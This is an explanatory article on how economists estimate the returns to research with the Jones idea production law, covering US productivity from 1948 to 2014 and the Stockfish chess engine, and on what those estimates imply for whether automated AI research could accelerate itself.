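# Econometric estimates of the returns to AI research and development

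## What the returns to research measure and why one is the threshold

The returns to research and development (R&D) measure how much more a technology improves when more research goes into it. Economists have estimated them for the US economy as a whole and for single fields such as computer hardware, crop yields and medicine. Recently, a few researchers have applied the same methods to artificial intelligence (AI) software, meaning the algorithms, training methods and other techniques that determine what a system can do with a given amount of computing.

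AI differs from crops in that a better AI system can itself do AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that signs of such a feedback loop have emerged over the past year. Suppose AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Each software improvement would let the same computers do more research, but the next improvement would probably be harder to find. Progress would speed up or slow down depending on which effect was stronger.

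*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the question with a toy model. A fixed set of computers at first runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, they last three months and four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, the third lasts little more than a month, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so doublings take longer if the research required triples and less time if it grows only one and a half times.

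### The Jones law of motion

To connect this argument with data, economists use a production function, an equation that links the quantity of an output to its inputs. They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same.

The production function for ideas behind most of the estimates for AI comes from the economist Charles Jones. In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods from the research group Epoch AI, it reads:

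(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the technology's level of efficiency or productivity. For AI software, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If half the computing is enough, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700, so A had grown 700-fold, doubling roughly every nine months.

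On the right-hand side, I is the research input a field uses in a given period, which can be researchers, papers, tests, computing or some combination. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to that input. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect a lower value because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results, an effect called "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only about 52%.

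The exponent β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder as A rises. At β = 0.5, doubling A lowers the growth rate from the same research effort by about 29%. If β were zero, past discoveries would not affect the difficulty of further proportional gains, and if it were negative, they would make those gains easier. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of estimates from other fields, which found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas and fairly strongly diminishing returns to research input. The remaining parameter, θ (theta), sets the overall speed and absorbs the units of measurement, but does not affect whether progress speeds up or slows down.

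Jones arrived at this form by correcting Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which β is zero and λ is one, so doubling a country's research effort permanently doubles its growth rate. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones argued that this "scale effects" prediction conflicts with the record of the industrialized economies. He noted in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995) that US growth rates show no large persistent changes, so a factor that permanently raises growth should show no such changes either, unless something else offsets it. A positive β removes the conflict because a constant number of researchers then produces ever slower growth, and steady growth requires a research workforce that keeps expanding. In a later account, Jones concludes that growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of researchers, and ultimately on population growth.

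### Why the threshold is one

How fast must research expand to keep A growing at the same rate? When A doubles, the factor A^(−β) shrinks by 2^β. To make up for that, I^λ has to grow by 2^β, and I itself by 2^(β/λ). The answer therefore depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, which economists call the returns to research:

r = λ/β

To keep A growing at a constant rate, research input has to grow about 1.8-fold during each doubling of A if r = 1.2, exactly twofold if r = 1, and about 2.4-fold if r = 0.8.

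As long as people do the research, the extra input has to come from hiring. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion piece to the survey, considers what changes under full automation. Let A now be the efficiency of AI systems, counted in hours of human-equivalent research per unit of computing, and let c be the stock of computing. Research input is then I = cA. Put into the Jones law, this gives:

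(dA/dt)/A = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right except A is constant. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate of A rises as A rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises, and if the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. For positive β, λ > β is the same condition as r > 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the supply of research, and when r > 1 that is more than efficiency needs to double again in the same time.

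Cunningham and colleagues call this outcome self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with A while human labour, computing and all other outside inputs stay fixed. They express the condition as an elasticity greater than one, meaning that a 1% rise in A must raise the absolute improvement per period, dA/dt, by more than 1%. Under the Jones law with a fixed human workforce, this elasticity is 1 − β, which exceeds one only if ideas get easier to find. Full automation raises it to 1 − β + λ.

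A numerical example shows how much small differences in β matter. Since the growth rate varies with A^(λ−β), each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive a more general version, 2^(β−λα), where α is the weight in research input of thinking, as opposed to computing for experiments. The simpler expression is the case α = 1. They assume λ = 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence on its value. The table uses the same λ to compare two values of β, and its unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

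| Doubling of A | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| 11th | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| 21st | 0.25 | 8.00 |

In the middle column, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. The durations form a shrinking geometric series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings take about 15 times as long as the first. If the first took two months, A would become infinite after two and a half years. This is called hyperbolic growth. Real software could not follow this path to the end, because any task requires some minimum of computing, so the parameters would have to change along the way. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. A still grows without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

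The value of r determines whether successive doublings take less or more time, but not how much less or more, so a forecast also needs λ. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and the whole series lasts about 29 times as long as the first doubling.

The threshold of one also depends on the assumption I = cA. If a 1% gain in efficiency added only 0.5% to research input, r would have to exceed two. Epoch AI points out that progress may depend on experiments as well as thought, in which case scarce computing could slow the feedback loop. A growing stock of computers, perhaps paid for by revenue from better AI, would have the opposite effect, adding research input that the equation leaves out. The equation also concerns the efficiency of running AI researchers, whereas much of the available data concerns the efficiency of training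 AI systems.

Researchers use several names for what happens when returns are above one. Epoch AI borrows "foom", and its opposite "fizzle", from the analyst Ajeya Cotra, and "software singularity" from Tom Davidson. Eth and Davidson prefer "software intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is a stronger claim than acceleration at a given moment.

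A value of r below one still allows a large one-off speed-up. When automated researchers take over, research input jumps from what the human staff could do to what the computers can supply. If it rises a hundredfold and λ is 0.6, A begins to grow about 16 times as fast as before. Whether growth then rises or falls from its new level is a separate question, so Davidson and Houlden give the initial speed-up its own parameter. With r below one growth falls, but the fall can be slow. In the same example with β = 0.75, A would have to increase by a factor of 100 million before growth returned to its old rate, although a fitted equation extrapolated that far deserves little trust. Eth and Davidson consider a more modest case with a first doubling of one month, r = 0.7 and no stepping-on-toes effect. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a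 little under a year. They estimate, very roughly, that this is in the same range as the yearly gains that leading AI systems were making at the time from software and hardware combined.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

The simplest estimate of r requires no statistics. On a balanced growth path, A and I each grow at a constant rate, which Erdil and colleagues write as g_A and g_I. The left-hand side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. The drag from harder ideas, β g_A, has to cancel exactly against the push from growing research input, λ g_I. Rearranging gives:

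r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

If a field's research workforce doubles every 18 months and its efficiency every 15 months, r is 18/15, or 1.2. Eth and Davidson instead define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. On a balanced growth path, cumulative research grows at the same rate as current research, so both definitions give the same number.

Erdil and colleagues call this ratio the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations. Its main weakness is that it assumes steady growth. If a field with a large staff stops hiring, g_I falls to zero while the existing staff keep raising A, so the ratio becomes infinite although neither λ nor β has changed. More generally, the ratio overstates r soon after growth in research input slows and understates it soon after growth picks up. Erdil and colleagues prove that the ratio also works away from the balanced path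 if research input rises continuously and λ is large. When λ is small, it can be very inaccurate. For the chess engine Stockfish, they obtain 2.4 from the growth rates and 0.825 from a full statistical fit, on opposite sides of the threshold.

The estimate of r also depends heavily on which inputs the analyst counts and how they measure A. In a young field, the number of people at the leading projects can grow far faster than the number in the whole field, because it starts from a lower base. The narrow count then yields a lower r than the broad one from the same record of progress. If researchers also had more computing for experiments every year, counting only researchers credits them with gains that came partly from the extra computing. The law suits a measure of A that grows exponentially when research input does, which a test score capped at 100% cannot do for long.

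Even a perfectly measured ratio does not determine λ and β separately. On a balanced growth path, exponents of 0.6 and 0.5 fit the data as well as exponents of 0.3 and 0.25, with θ adjusted to match, and a longer record of the same steady growth would not help. Yet when time is measured in units of the first doubling, the first pair reaches the infinite limit in about half the time of the second. To tell them apart, an analyst needs data from periods when research input grew unusually fast or slowly. Because the law has three unknown parameters, Erdil and colleagues say that estimating them takes at least three periods with known research input and known growth in A, or four if the data contain even the simplest kind of noise.

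## Productivity and researchers in the United States, 1948 to 2014

One of the most influential estimates of the returns to research, for the US economy as a whole, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper compares research effort with its results across industries, products and firms, and finds that effort was rising while output per researcher fell sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Later estimates for software are made the same way, by choosing a series for the technology's level A and another for research input I, then fitting the Jones law to both.

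For the whole economy, A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain. If a country produces 2% more with the same workers, machines and buildings, its TFP has risen by 2%.

No agency publishes a matching count of researchers, so Bloom and his co-authors built one from spending. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team added up private and government investment in intellectual property and divided the total by an estimate of a researcher's wage, the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Dividing by the wage removes the effect of pay rises, so if spending doubles only because salaries double, the estimated number of researchers stays the same. However, a college graduate in 1949 was a different kind of worker from one in 2015, and investment in intellectual property may not fund the kind of research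 that raises TFP.

To estimate β, Bloom and his co-authors compared an early period (1) with a late one (2). Writing the Jones law for each period, dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms gives:

β = [λ ln(I₂/I₁) − ln(g₂/g₁)] / ln(A₂/A₁)

Here g is the growth rate of TFP. Growth was averaged over a decade at each end of a much longer interval, which reduces noise. Erdil and colleagues estimate the resulting error at a few percent but advise against the method because better ones need no more data. The formula also needs a value for λ. Bloom and his co-authors assumed λ = 1 and obtained a β of about 3.1, so the returns to research are 1/3.1, or about 0.32. At that value, research input has to grow almost ninefold each time TFP doubles for TFP growth to stay constant.

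The assumption about λ matters less for r than for β. If TFP grows equally fast in both periods, the term ln(g₂/g₁) is zero and β is proportional to λ. Assuming λ = 0.5 would then halve β but leave r unchanged, because r is the ratio of TFP growth to research input growth. From 1948 to 2014, US TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the ratio is about 0.27.

### Why a regression cannot separate the exponents

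The two-period comparison ignores most of the years in between. A regression can use all of them, because taking logarithms turns the Jones law into a sum:

ln g_t = ln θ − β ln A_t + λ ln I_t + ε_t

In this equation, g_t is the growth of TFP over year t, measured as ln(A_{t+1}/A_t), and ε_t is random noise. Ordinary least squares finds the values of ln θ, β and λ that minimize the sum of squared errors. The approach is an approximation that works when A and I change little within each period. The economist Argentino Pessoa used it in 2005 on data from OECD countries.

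The left-hand side is defined only if productivity rises every year, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983. Measuring growth over longer periods would remove some negative values, but research input would then vary more within each period, which makes the approximation worse. Erdil and colleagues therefore did not run this regression on the US data.

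Even a series without dips would not separate λ from β well, because TFP and research input have risen together for decades, a problem called collinearity. Halving both exponents therefore hardly changes the fit, much as on a balanced growth path. The halved exponents give different predictions only in years when research input moves away from its usual path relative to TFP, and the US data contain few such years.

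Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much information is lost when the two series are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, n observations are worth only n(1 − ρ²) uncorrelated ones for estimating the two exponents separately. In the US data ρ is 0.974, so 1 − ρ² is about 0.051 and the 67 yearly values from 1948 to 2014 are worth about 3. Matching 67 years of uncorrelated data would take some 1,300 years of data with this correlation. The correlation affects estimates of the ratio λ/β much less, because all the pairs of exponents that fit the data well have nearly the same ratio.

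### The maximum-likelihood estimate

To allow for years in which productivity falls, Erdil and colleagues added random shocks to the Jones law:

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

The first term on the right is the original law. In the second, dW is a normally distributed shock, and σ sets its typical size. TFP falls whenever a negative shock outweighs the first term. The exponents in the second term give extra research the same effect as extra time. If expected progress in a year doubles, the variance of the shocks doubles too, as it would if two years had passed. Maximum likelihood then selects the parameters that make the recorded history of TFP most probable.

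The table compares the results, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the same process produced new data.

| Estimate | β | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of growth rates, 1948–2014 | – | – | 0.27 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 3.1 | 1 (assumed) | 0.32 |
| Erdil and colleagues, maximum likelihood | 5.42 (2.51) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.245 |
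| The same, counting only refits with λ > 0 | – | – | 0.251 (0.056) |

Erdil and his co-authors calculated the standard errors with a bootstrap, refitting the model 100 times to artificially varied data. The standard errors imply a 95% range of very roughly 0.5 to 10 for β and −0.3 to 2.9 for λ. Both ranges contain the values of Bloom and his co-authors, along with many other values.

The bootstrap gave a standard error of 17.4 for r, about 70 times the estimate of 0.245. Erdil and colleagues explain that the true standard error is infinite, because r is a ratio of two noisy estimates, λ and β. The estimate of β is only a little more than two standard errors above zero, so refits occasionally produce a β very close to zero. If λ is 0.1, r is 0.25 when β is 0.4, 10 when β is 0.01, and −10 when β is −0.01. The ratio can grow without limit as β approaches zero, and extreme values occur often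 enough that its variance does not converge, however many refits are added. The figure of 17.4 mostly reflects how close β happened to come to zero in 100 refits. The ratio would be stable if λ always shrank in exact proportion to β, but the two estimates are imperfectly correlated.

The six troublesome refits, out of 100, had a negative λ, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Without them, the median of r is 0.251 and its standard error is 0.056. Because λ and β tend to be low in the same refits, discarding negative values of λ also removes most of the cases in which β is near zero. A small chance of such a case remains, so the standard error would probably still be infinite in theory, and percentiles would be a safer summary. The smaller standard error also depends on the assumption that research helps, which does not come from the data.

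Erdil and colleagues tested how well the data support that assumption by comparing their best fit with the best fit of a model in which λ is zero, so that research input has no effect on TFP. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if research input had no effect, an improvement in fit at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The share of refits with a negative λ suggests a p-value of about 0.06. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

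The inputs have so little independent variation that the test could easily miss a large effect, and λ = 1 is well within the margin of error, so this result does not show that research has no effect. But the case for a link between this count of researchers and US productivity has to come from elsewhere. Erdil and his co-authors think that anyone who already accepts such a link can rely on the estimates of r and on the finding that ideas get harder to find. For anyone who does not, they think even the claim that β is well above zero is open to doubt.

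The two meta-analyses that Erdil and colleagues cite, both by the economists Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira, provide estimates from other data. Their 2020 result for research input suggests that λ is below one, the value Bloom and his co-authors assumed. Their 2018 analysis found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. This finding is hard to compare with a β of 3.1 or 5.4, though it seems milder. Some studies in this literature measure ideas by patents and others by TFP, and the size of β depends on the measure. For example, if a field's patents grow twice as fast as its productivity from the same research, measuring ideas by patents gives half the β that measuring them by productivity does, for any given λ.

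### Whether productivity measures ideas

The choice of A affects r directly. TFP growth is the economic growth left after economists subtract everything they can measure, so it changes whenever they subtract something else. In a 2022 model, Jones separates out gains from moving workers and capital to where they are more useful. If such gains accounted for a quarter of US TFP growth, the simple ratio would fall from 0.27 to about 0.21. TFP growth also depends on how output is estimated. One study estimates that Chinese TFP grew 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another data set with a different output series shows growth near zero. Erdil and colleagues say that US output figures are much less controversial.

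Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make a harsher criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They argue that nobody should use TFP to measure innovation. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. The economic crises of the period may explain the fall, but if so, TFP growth in good years may also owe more to the state of the economy than to technology. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real income per person had doubled. TFP also misses much of the value of free products. Wikipedia adds almost nothing to measured output, although it displaced printed encyclopedias whose sales were counted.

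If measured TFP leaves out a large part of technological progress, the ratio of 0.27 is too low. But true progress would have had to average 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, nearly four times the measured rate, for the ratio to reach one. Guzey and his co-authors offer no corrected figure and conclude that existing measures are not good enough to tell whether ideas are getting harder to find.

Guzey and colleagues also object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Bloom and colleagues define a constant flow of ideas as one that raises A by a constant percentage each year. By that definition, semiconductor researchers became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same researchers became about 64,000 times more productive. They point out that US TFP has risen along a straight line since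 1950 and see no reason to treat it as exponential.

This objection is weaker for the whole economy than for computer chips. Multiplying the Jones law by A gives the absolute gain per period, dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) I^λ. When β is greater than one, as in both estimates for the US, the absolute gain from a given research effort also shrinks as A rises. In the raw figures, TFP follows a straight line, rising by about the same amount every year, while research input grew almost thirtyfold between 1948 and 2014. The absolute gain per researcher therefore fell by a factor of almost thirty.

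The simple ratio of growth rates assumes that TFP grows by a steady percentage, so it is less reliable when TFP grows in a straight line. If the percentage falls while research input keeps growing at the same rate, ideas must be getting harder to find faster than the extra research can offset, and the ratio overstates r. The lower maximum likelihood estimate, 0.245, is consistent with this overstatement.

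### Whether spending measures researchers

The input series has attracted similar criticism. The 18-fold increase in semiconductor researchers includes all research at the main chip companies. When Bloom and colleagues exclude work on other products, the increase falls to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then assume that semiconductor research now serves twice as many purposes, that the average researcher has become four times less productive because talented people moved into software, and that ageing companies make everyone half as productive. Together these assumptions would turn the eightfold increase into a halving, which would mean that chip ideas had become easier to find. Guzey and colleagues do not believe this result. Their three assumptions are guesses, but the exercise shows how much depends on adjustments that nobody has measured well.

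Their essay includes a response from the four economists as an appendix. In the original paper, the economists had already considered some of the alternatives for the whole economy, such as counting foreign research or removing gains from better allocation, and stated that reasonable variations would not change their basic conclusion. Erdil and colleagues think the weak statistical connection between research input and TFP strengthens the criticism, since a good fit would have been at least some evidence for the chosen series.

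Ekerdt and Wu (2024) have since modeled one of the guesses, the decline in average talent. In a November 2024 draft of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, they estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The share of the workforce in research roughly tripled over that period. If the most able people became researchers first, each expansion brought in people who were less suited to the work. In that case, headcounts and wage-adjusted spending both overstate how fast real research input grew.

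Their evidence comes from earnings. In surveys of US college graduates, people who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than the average researcher. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal, as one would expect if the profession drew on a wider range of ability. In the model, most of the decline comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, which slightly raised average ability.

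Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional because it stops once the share of researchers in the workforce stops rising. β, which measures the permanent difficulty of finding ideas, is therefore smaller than it looks. The correction raises long-run growth in Jones-type models by a factor of 1.85, or about half a percentage point a year in one version. When λ is one, long-run growth in these models is r times the growth of the labour force, so r also rises by a factor of 1.85. This raises the 0.32 estimated by Bloom and his co-authors to about 0.6. A cruder calculation gives a smaller change. A 49% decline over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. Subtracting that from the 5.15% growth of research input raises the simple ratio from 0.27 to only 0.36, which, like 0.6, is well below one.

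In a supplemental appendix of July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that does not depend on earnings. They compare Americans from two surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, who took the same aptitude test. Among those who became scientists and engineers, the later group had lower and more widely spread scores, while people in other occupations showed no such change. They also find that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations per year of patenting than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the grant. Differences between fields of technology and in the number of co-inventors explain little of the gap.

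Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge another possible explanation for the patent figures. As knowledge accumulates, new inventors may need longer to reach the frontier of their field, so a later generation could achieve less early in its career without being any less able. This effect would continue after the research workforce stopped expanding, so it would belong in β.

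## The Stockfish chess engine, 2013 to 2024

Computer chess has public records of research input and results, whereas economists studying the US economy have to construct the series for both research input and productivity. Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine, a program that calculates chess moves, and has been among the strongest in the world for years. Since 2013 its developers have tested their ideas on a shared system called Fishtest. From the project's records, Erdil and colleagues obtained 255 dated measurements of playing strength and a count of the tests completed each day. These are the best data on any field of software in their survey.

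Developers submit patches, or proposed code changes, to Fishtest. Volunteers' computers download the current and patched engines and play them against each other in the background, and the server stops the test once the result is statistically significant. Most patches fail. For version 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept about one in 65, while volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. A patch can pass with a tiny improvement. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest conditions* (2023), a blog's copy of the project's test data, a patch that makes the engine 0.7% faster has an even chance of passing the slower of two standard tests.

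### From Elo points to computing saved

In the Jones law, I is the number of tests per day. The efficiency A takes more work, because the project measures strength in Elo points. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the share of the points each side will score, so a player 100 points ahead can expect about 64%. To turn such a lead into algorithmic efficiency, Erdil and his co-authors use an estimate of how much faster the old version would have to run to match the new one. For a gain of ΔE points, the formula is:

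A_new/A_old = exp(ΔE/143)

A gain of 10 points raises A by about 7%, and a gain of 99 points doubles it.

The constant, 142.987 before rounding, comes from speed-up experiments. In games with one minute per side and an extra 0.6 seconds per move, speed-ups of 4%, 8% and 16% gained 4.7, 12.2 and 20.9 Elo points. A least-squares fit of these gains to the logarithm of speed gives the same constant to three decimal places. The formula therefore extrapolates from speed-ups of at most 16% to a decade in which A grew on the order of a hundredfold.

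### A model with jumps

Stockfish's efficiency rose mostly in small steps, with one large leap in 2020. Until then, the engine judged positions with a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts and tuned on Fishtest. On August 6, 2020, developers added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network"). Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost.

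The model for US productivity allowed only normally distributed shocks, which make a leap of this size almost impossible. Erdil and colleagues warn that using such a model on data with jumps can bias the exponents. For Stockfish they chose a random process X that can jump:

d(A^β)/A^β = β dX(τ), where dτ = A^(−β) I^λ dt

τ works like a clock for research. More tests make the clock run faster and a higher A makes it run slower, by the same factors as in the Jones law. As the clock advances, X rises at a constant average rate and fluctuates around that trend. Without the fluctuations, X would equal θτ and the equation would reduce to the Jones law.

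The fluctuations follow a stable distribution. This family includes the normal distribution and also heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Erdil and his co-authors allow only upward jumps. They use maximum likelihood to estimate the exponents, the drift, the typical size of the fluctuations and the heaviness of the tail together. Even in simulations of the fitted model, jumps like the one in 2020 are uncommon.

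Programmers of shogi (Japanese chess) first introduced the technique behind the leap, and the Stockfish developers adapted it. Fishtest's count includes none of that earlier research, and the model treats the leap as a chance event during testing.

### The estimate and its uncertainty

The table gives the fitted values. The standard errors come from 100 bootstrap refits, and the intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

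| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Doubling the number of tests raises the rate of progress by about 31%, but each doubling of efficiency lowers the rate by about 28% if the number of tests stays the same. To keep efficiency growing at a constant rate, the number of tests has to grow 2.3-fold each time efficiency doubles.

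The estimates of the exponents are much more precise for Stockfish than for the US economy, because test counts were less collinear with efficiency, rising and falling without following it closely. The estimate of β is also seven standard errors above zero, so the ratio λ/β is stable across refits.

The threshold of one lies well inside the interval for r. If returns were exactly one and the errors roughly normal, an estimate of 0.825 or less would occur about 12% of the time. The data are therefore too imprecise to show whether returns are above or below one, although they fit poorly with a value as low as the 0.25 estimated for US productivity. If the central estimates held for fully automated research, each doubling of A would take only about 6% longer than the last.

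To check whether tests matter at all, Erdil and colleagues repeated their comparison with a model in which λ is zero. The p-value was 0.004, against 0.13 for the US. However, 0.004 does not fit well with the reported standard error. An estimate of 0.392 with a standard error of 0.079 is five standard errors from zero, which would normally mean a p-value below one in a million. A p-value of 0.004 corresponds to fewer than three. The two methods need not match exactly when the data have heavy tails, but the gap suggests that the bootstrap understates the uncertainty in λ. If so, the interval for r is also too narrow.

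Erdil and his co-authors also cross-validated the two models by fitting each to the first 80% of the measurements and comparing the probabilities they gave to the remaining 20%. The model with a free λ did better by 2.79 nats (units of natural log probability), which means it gave the later measurements about 16 times (e^2.79) the probability that the other model did. Spread over roughly 50 measurements, the advantage is less than 6% for each.

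The result also depends on where the data are split. Erdil and his co-authors put the leap of 2020 in the first part because otherwise both models would have been fitted to a period with only small fluctuations, and the winner would have been the one whose fitted tail happened to be heavier. They call the evidence weaker than they would like and think additional controls or a different specification could plausibly overturn it.

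### How the conversion affects r

The standard errors do not account for uncertainty in the conversion from Elo points to computing, and r is inversely proportional to the constant in that conversion. If the true constant were half as large, the true efficiency series would be the square of the calculated one. The model would fit the squared series equally well with the same λ and half the β, which would double r. A constant of 118 instead of 143 would raise the central estimate of r to one.

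In the speed experiments' faster games, with ten seconds per side, a 1% speed-up gains 2.10 points instead of 1.43. This corresponds to a constant of about 210 and an r of about 0.56.

Other evidence suggests that the constant is too high for recent versions. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, Adam Hair describes matches between copies of another engine, Gaviota, in which one copy searched twice as many positions per move as the other. Its advantage in Elo points shrank as the quality of play rose, but much less so when he left out draws. Strong engines draw more often, so the same saving in computing produces a smaller lead.

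Comparing releases gives a similar result. The Stockfish team says that version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. By the formula, a sixfold saving is worth 256 Elo points. But version 15 gained 36 points over version 14, and version 17 gained up to 46 over version 16, so version 16 would have had to gain about 174 over version 15 to reach that total. The two latest releases, versions 18 and 19, each gained at most about 45. If version 16 gained a similar amount, the constant for these versions is nearer 70.

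Release announcements are weaker evidence than controlled measurements, and speed in analysis may differ from strength in matches. But if each Elo point now corresponds to a larger increase in computing than it once did, recent progress was faster than the calculated series shows. In that case, the fit overstates how much harder improvements became, and its estimate of r is too low. This uncertainty is at least as large as the uncertainty measured by the standard error.

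### Why the ratio of growth rates fails

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the monthly average of daily tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value of 0.825. This division is exact only on a balanced growth path, and Stockfish was far from one. At the fitted value, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year.

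Under the Jones law, a field that does a lot of research while improvements are still easy to find progresses quickly at first, then slows towards its balanced path. Stockfish was probably in this position, because Fishtest made large-scale testing possible almost at once. The ratio includes all of the progress that this initial expansion in testing made possible, but only the growth in testing that came after it.

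How long the slowdown takes depends on λ. Since λ is 0.392, a 23% annual increase in testing raises effective research input by only about 9% a year. At that pace, once growth in A is fairly close to its long-run rate, the remaining gap takes almost eight years to halve. Without random shocks, the fitted exponents imply that a field averaging 55% growth over ten years would start at about 165% a year and end at about 30%, still well above the long-run rate of 19%. With a larger λ, growth would converge faster and the ratio would be less misleading.

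The 2020 leap adds to the error because it raised the average growth of A, and the ratio attributes all of that growth to testing. The fitted model can attribute part of it to a random jump.

### Whether testing causes progress

The model assumes that the number of tests does not depend on how promising the work looks. But developers choose when to submit patches and volunteers choose when to lend their computers, so the number of tests may be endogenous, meaning that it responds to conditions that also affect the output.

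The estimate of λ could be biased in either direction. If a promising new technique attracts developers, tests and progress rise together even if the additional tests contribute little, and the fit overstates λ. If developers test more when improvements become scarce, heavy testing coincides with slow progress and the fit understates λ. Fishtest's stopping rule could also link test counts to progress, even if effort never changed. A marginal patch needs many more games than one that clearly helps or harms, so the same donated computing may complete fewer tests when improvements get smaller.

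The effect on r is harder to predict because correcting λ might also change β. If β stayed at 0.476, however, r would reach one when λ reached 0.476. For that, the fit would only have to understate λ by a little under a fifth.

The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects the rate of progress only by changing research input. For example, if heatwaves made volunteers switch off their computers, an analyst could compare progress after hot and mild weeks and attribute the difference to testing, since weather does not affect the quality of chess ideas. A usable instrument would have to change the worldwide test count often and substantially without disturbing the developers' own work. Erdil and colleagues found no variable with enough data for which assuming no other effect on progress was much more plausible than assuming that test counts are independent. They add that instruments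 usually make estimates noisier.

### Chess tests and AI research

Epoch AI calls the Stockfish result weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, if AI research is at all like improving a chess engine. The comparison is good in one respect, because Stockfish's A measures the efficiency of running a program rather than training one, as the feedback argument requires.

The input is harder to compare because each Fishtest run combines a developer's idea with donated computing, and the count of runs does not separate the two. By version 16, the Stockfish team could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores. If AI systems took over the developers' work while the stock of computers stayed fixed, they could write far more patches than Fishtest could test. The estimated λ describes an increase in both tests and the computing for them, so it may overstate what additional researchers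 could achieve alone. Better researchers might also speed up progress without adding tests, by raising the share of patches that succeed above one in 65. The estimate provides little information about this effect.

The count of tests also leaves out neural network training, a growing part of developers' work since 2020. Around version 14, the project gained a training program that uses graphics processors and produces a strong network in a couple of hours. For version 19, the team applied new training methods to hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a network from Leela, a separate chess project. If training and borrowed research grew faster than the number of tests during the sample, total research input grew by more than 23% a year and the fitted r is too high.

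Chess research is also unusually easy to evaluate. Stockfish developers only need the engine to win games, and they can test a patch by having it play short ones. AI developers want many abilities from the same system, and an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. These differences could slow AI research for a given amount of effort, which would lower θ. They would change r only if they altered how progress responds to more research or how quickly improvements become harder to find, and the chess data cannot show whether they do.

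## Four software fields with one measured growth rate each

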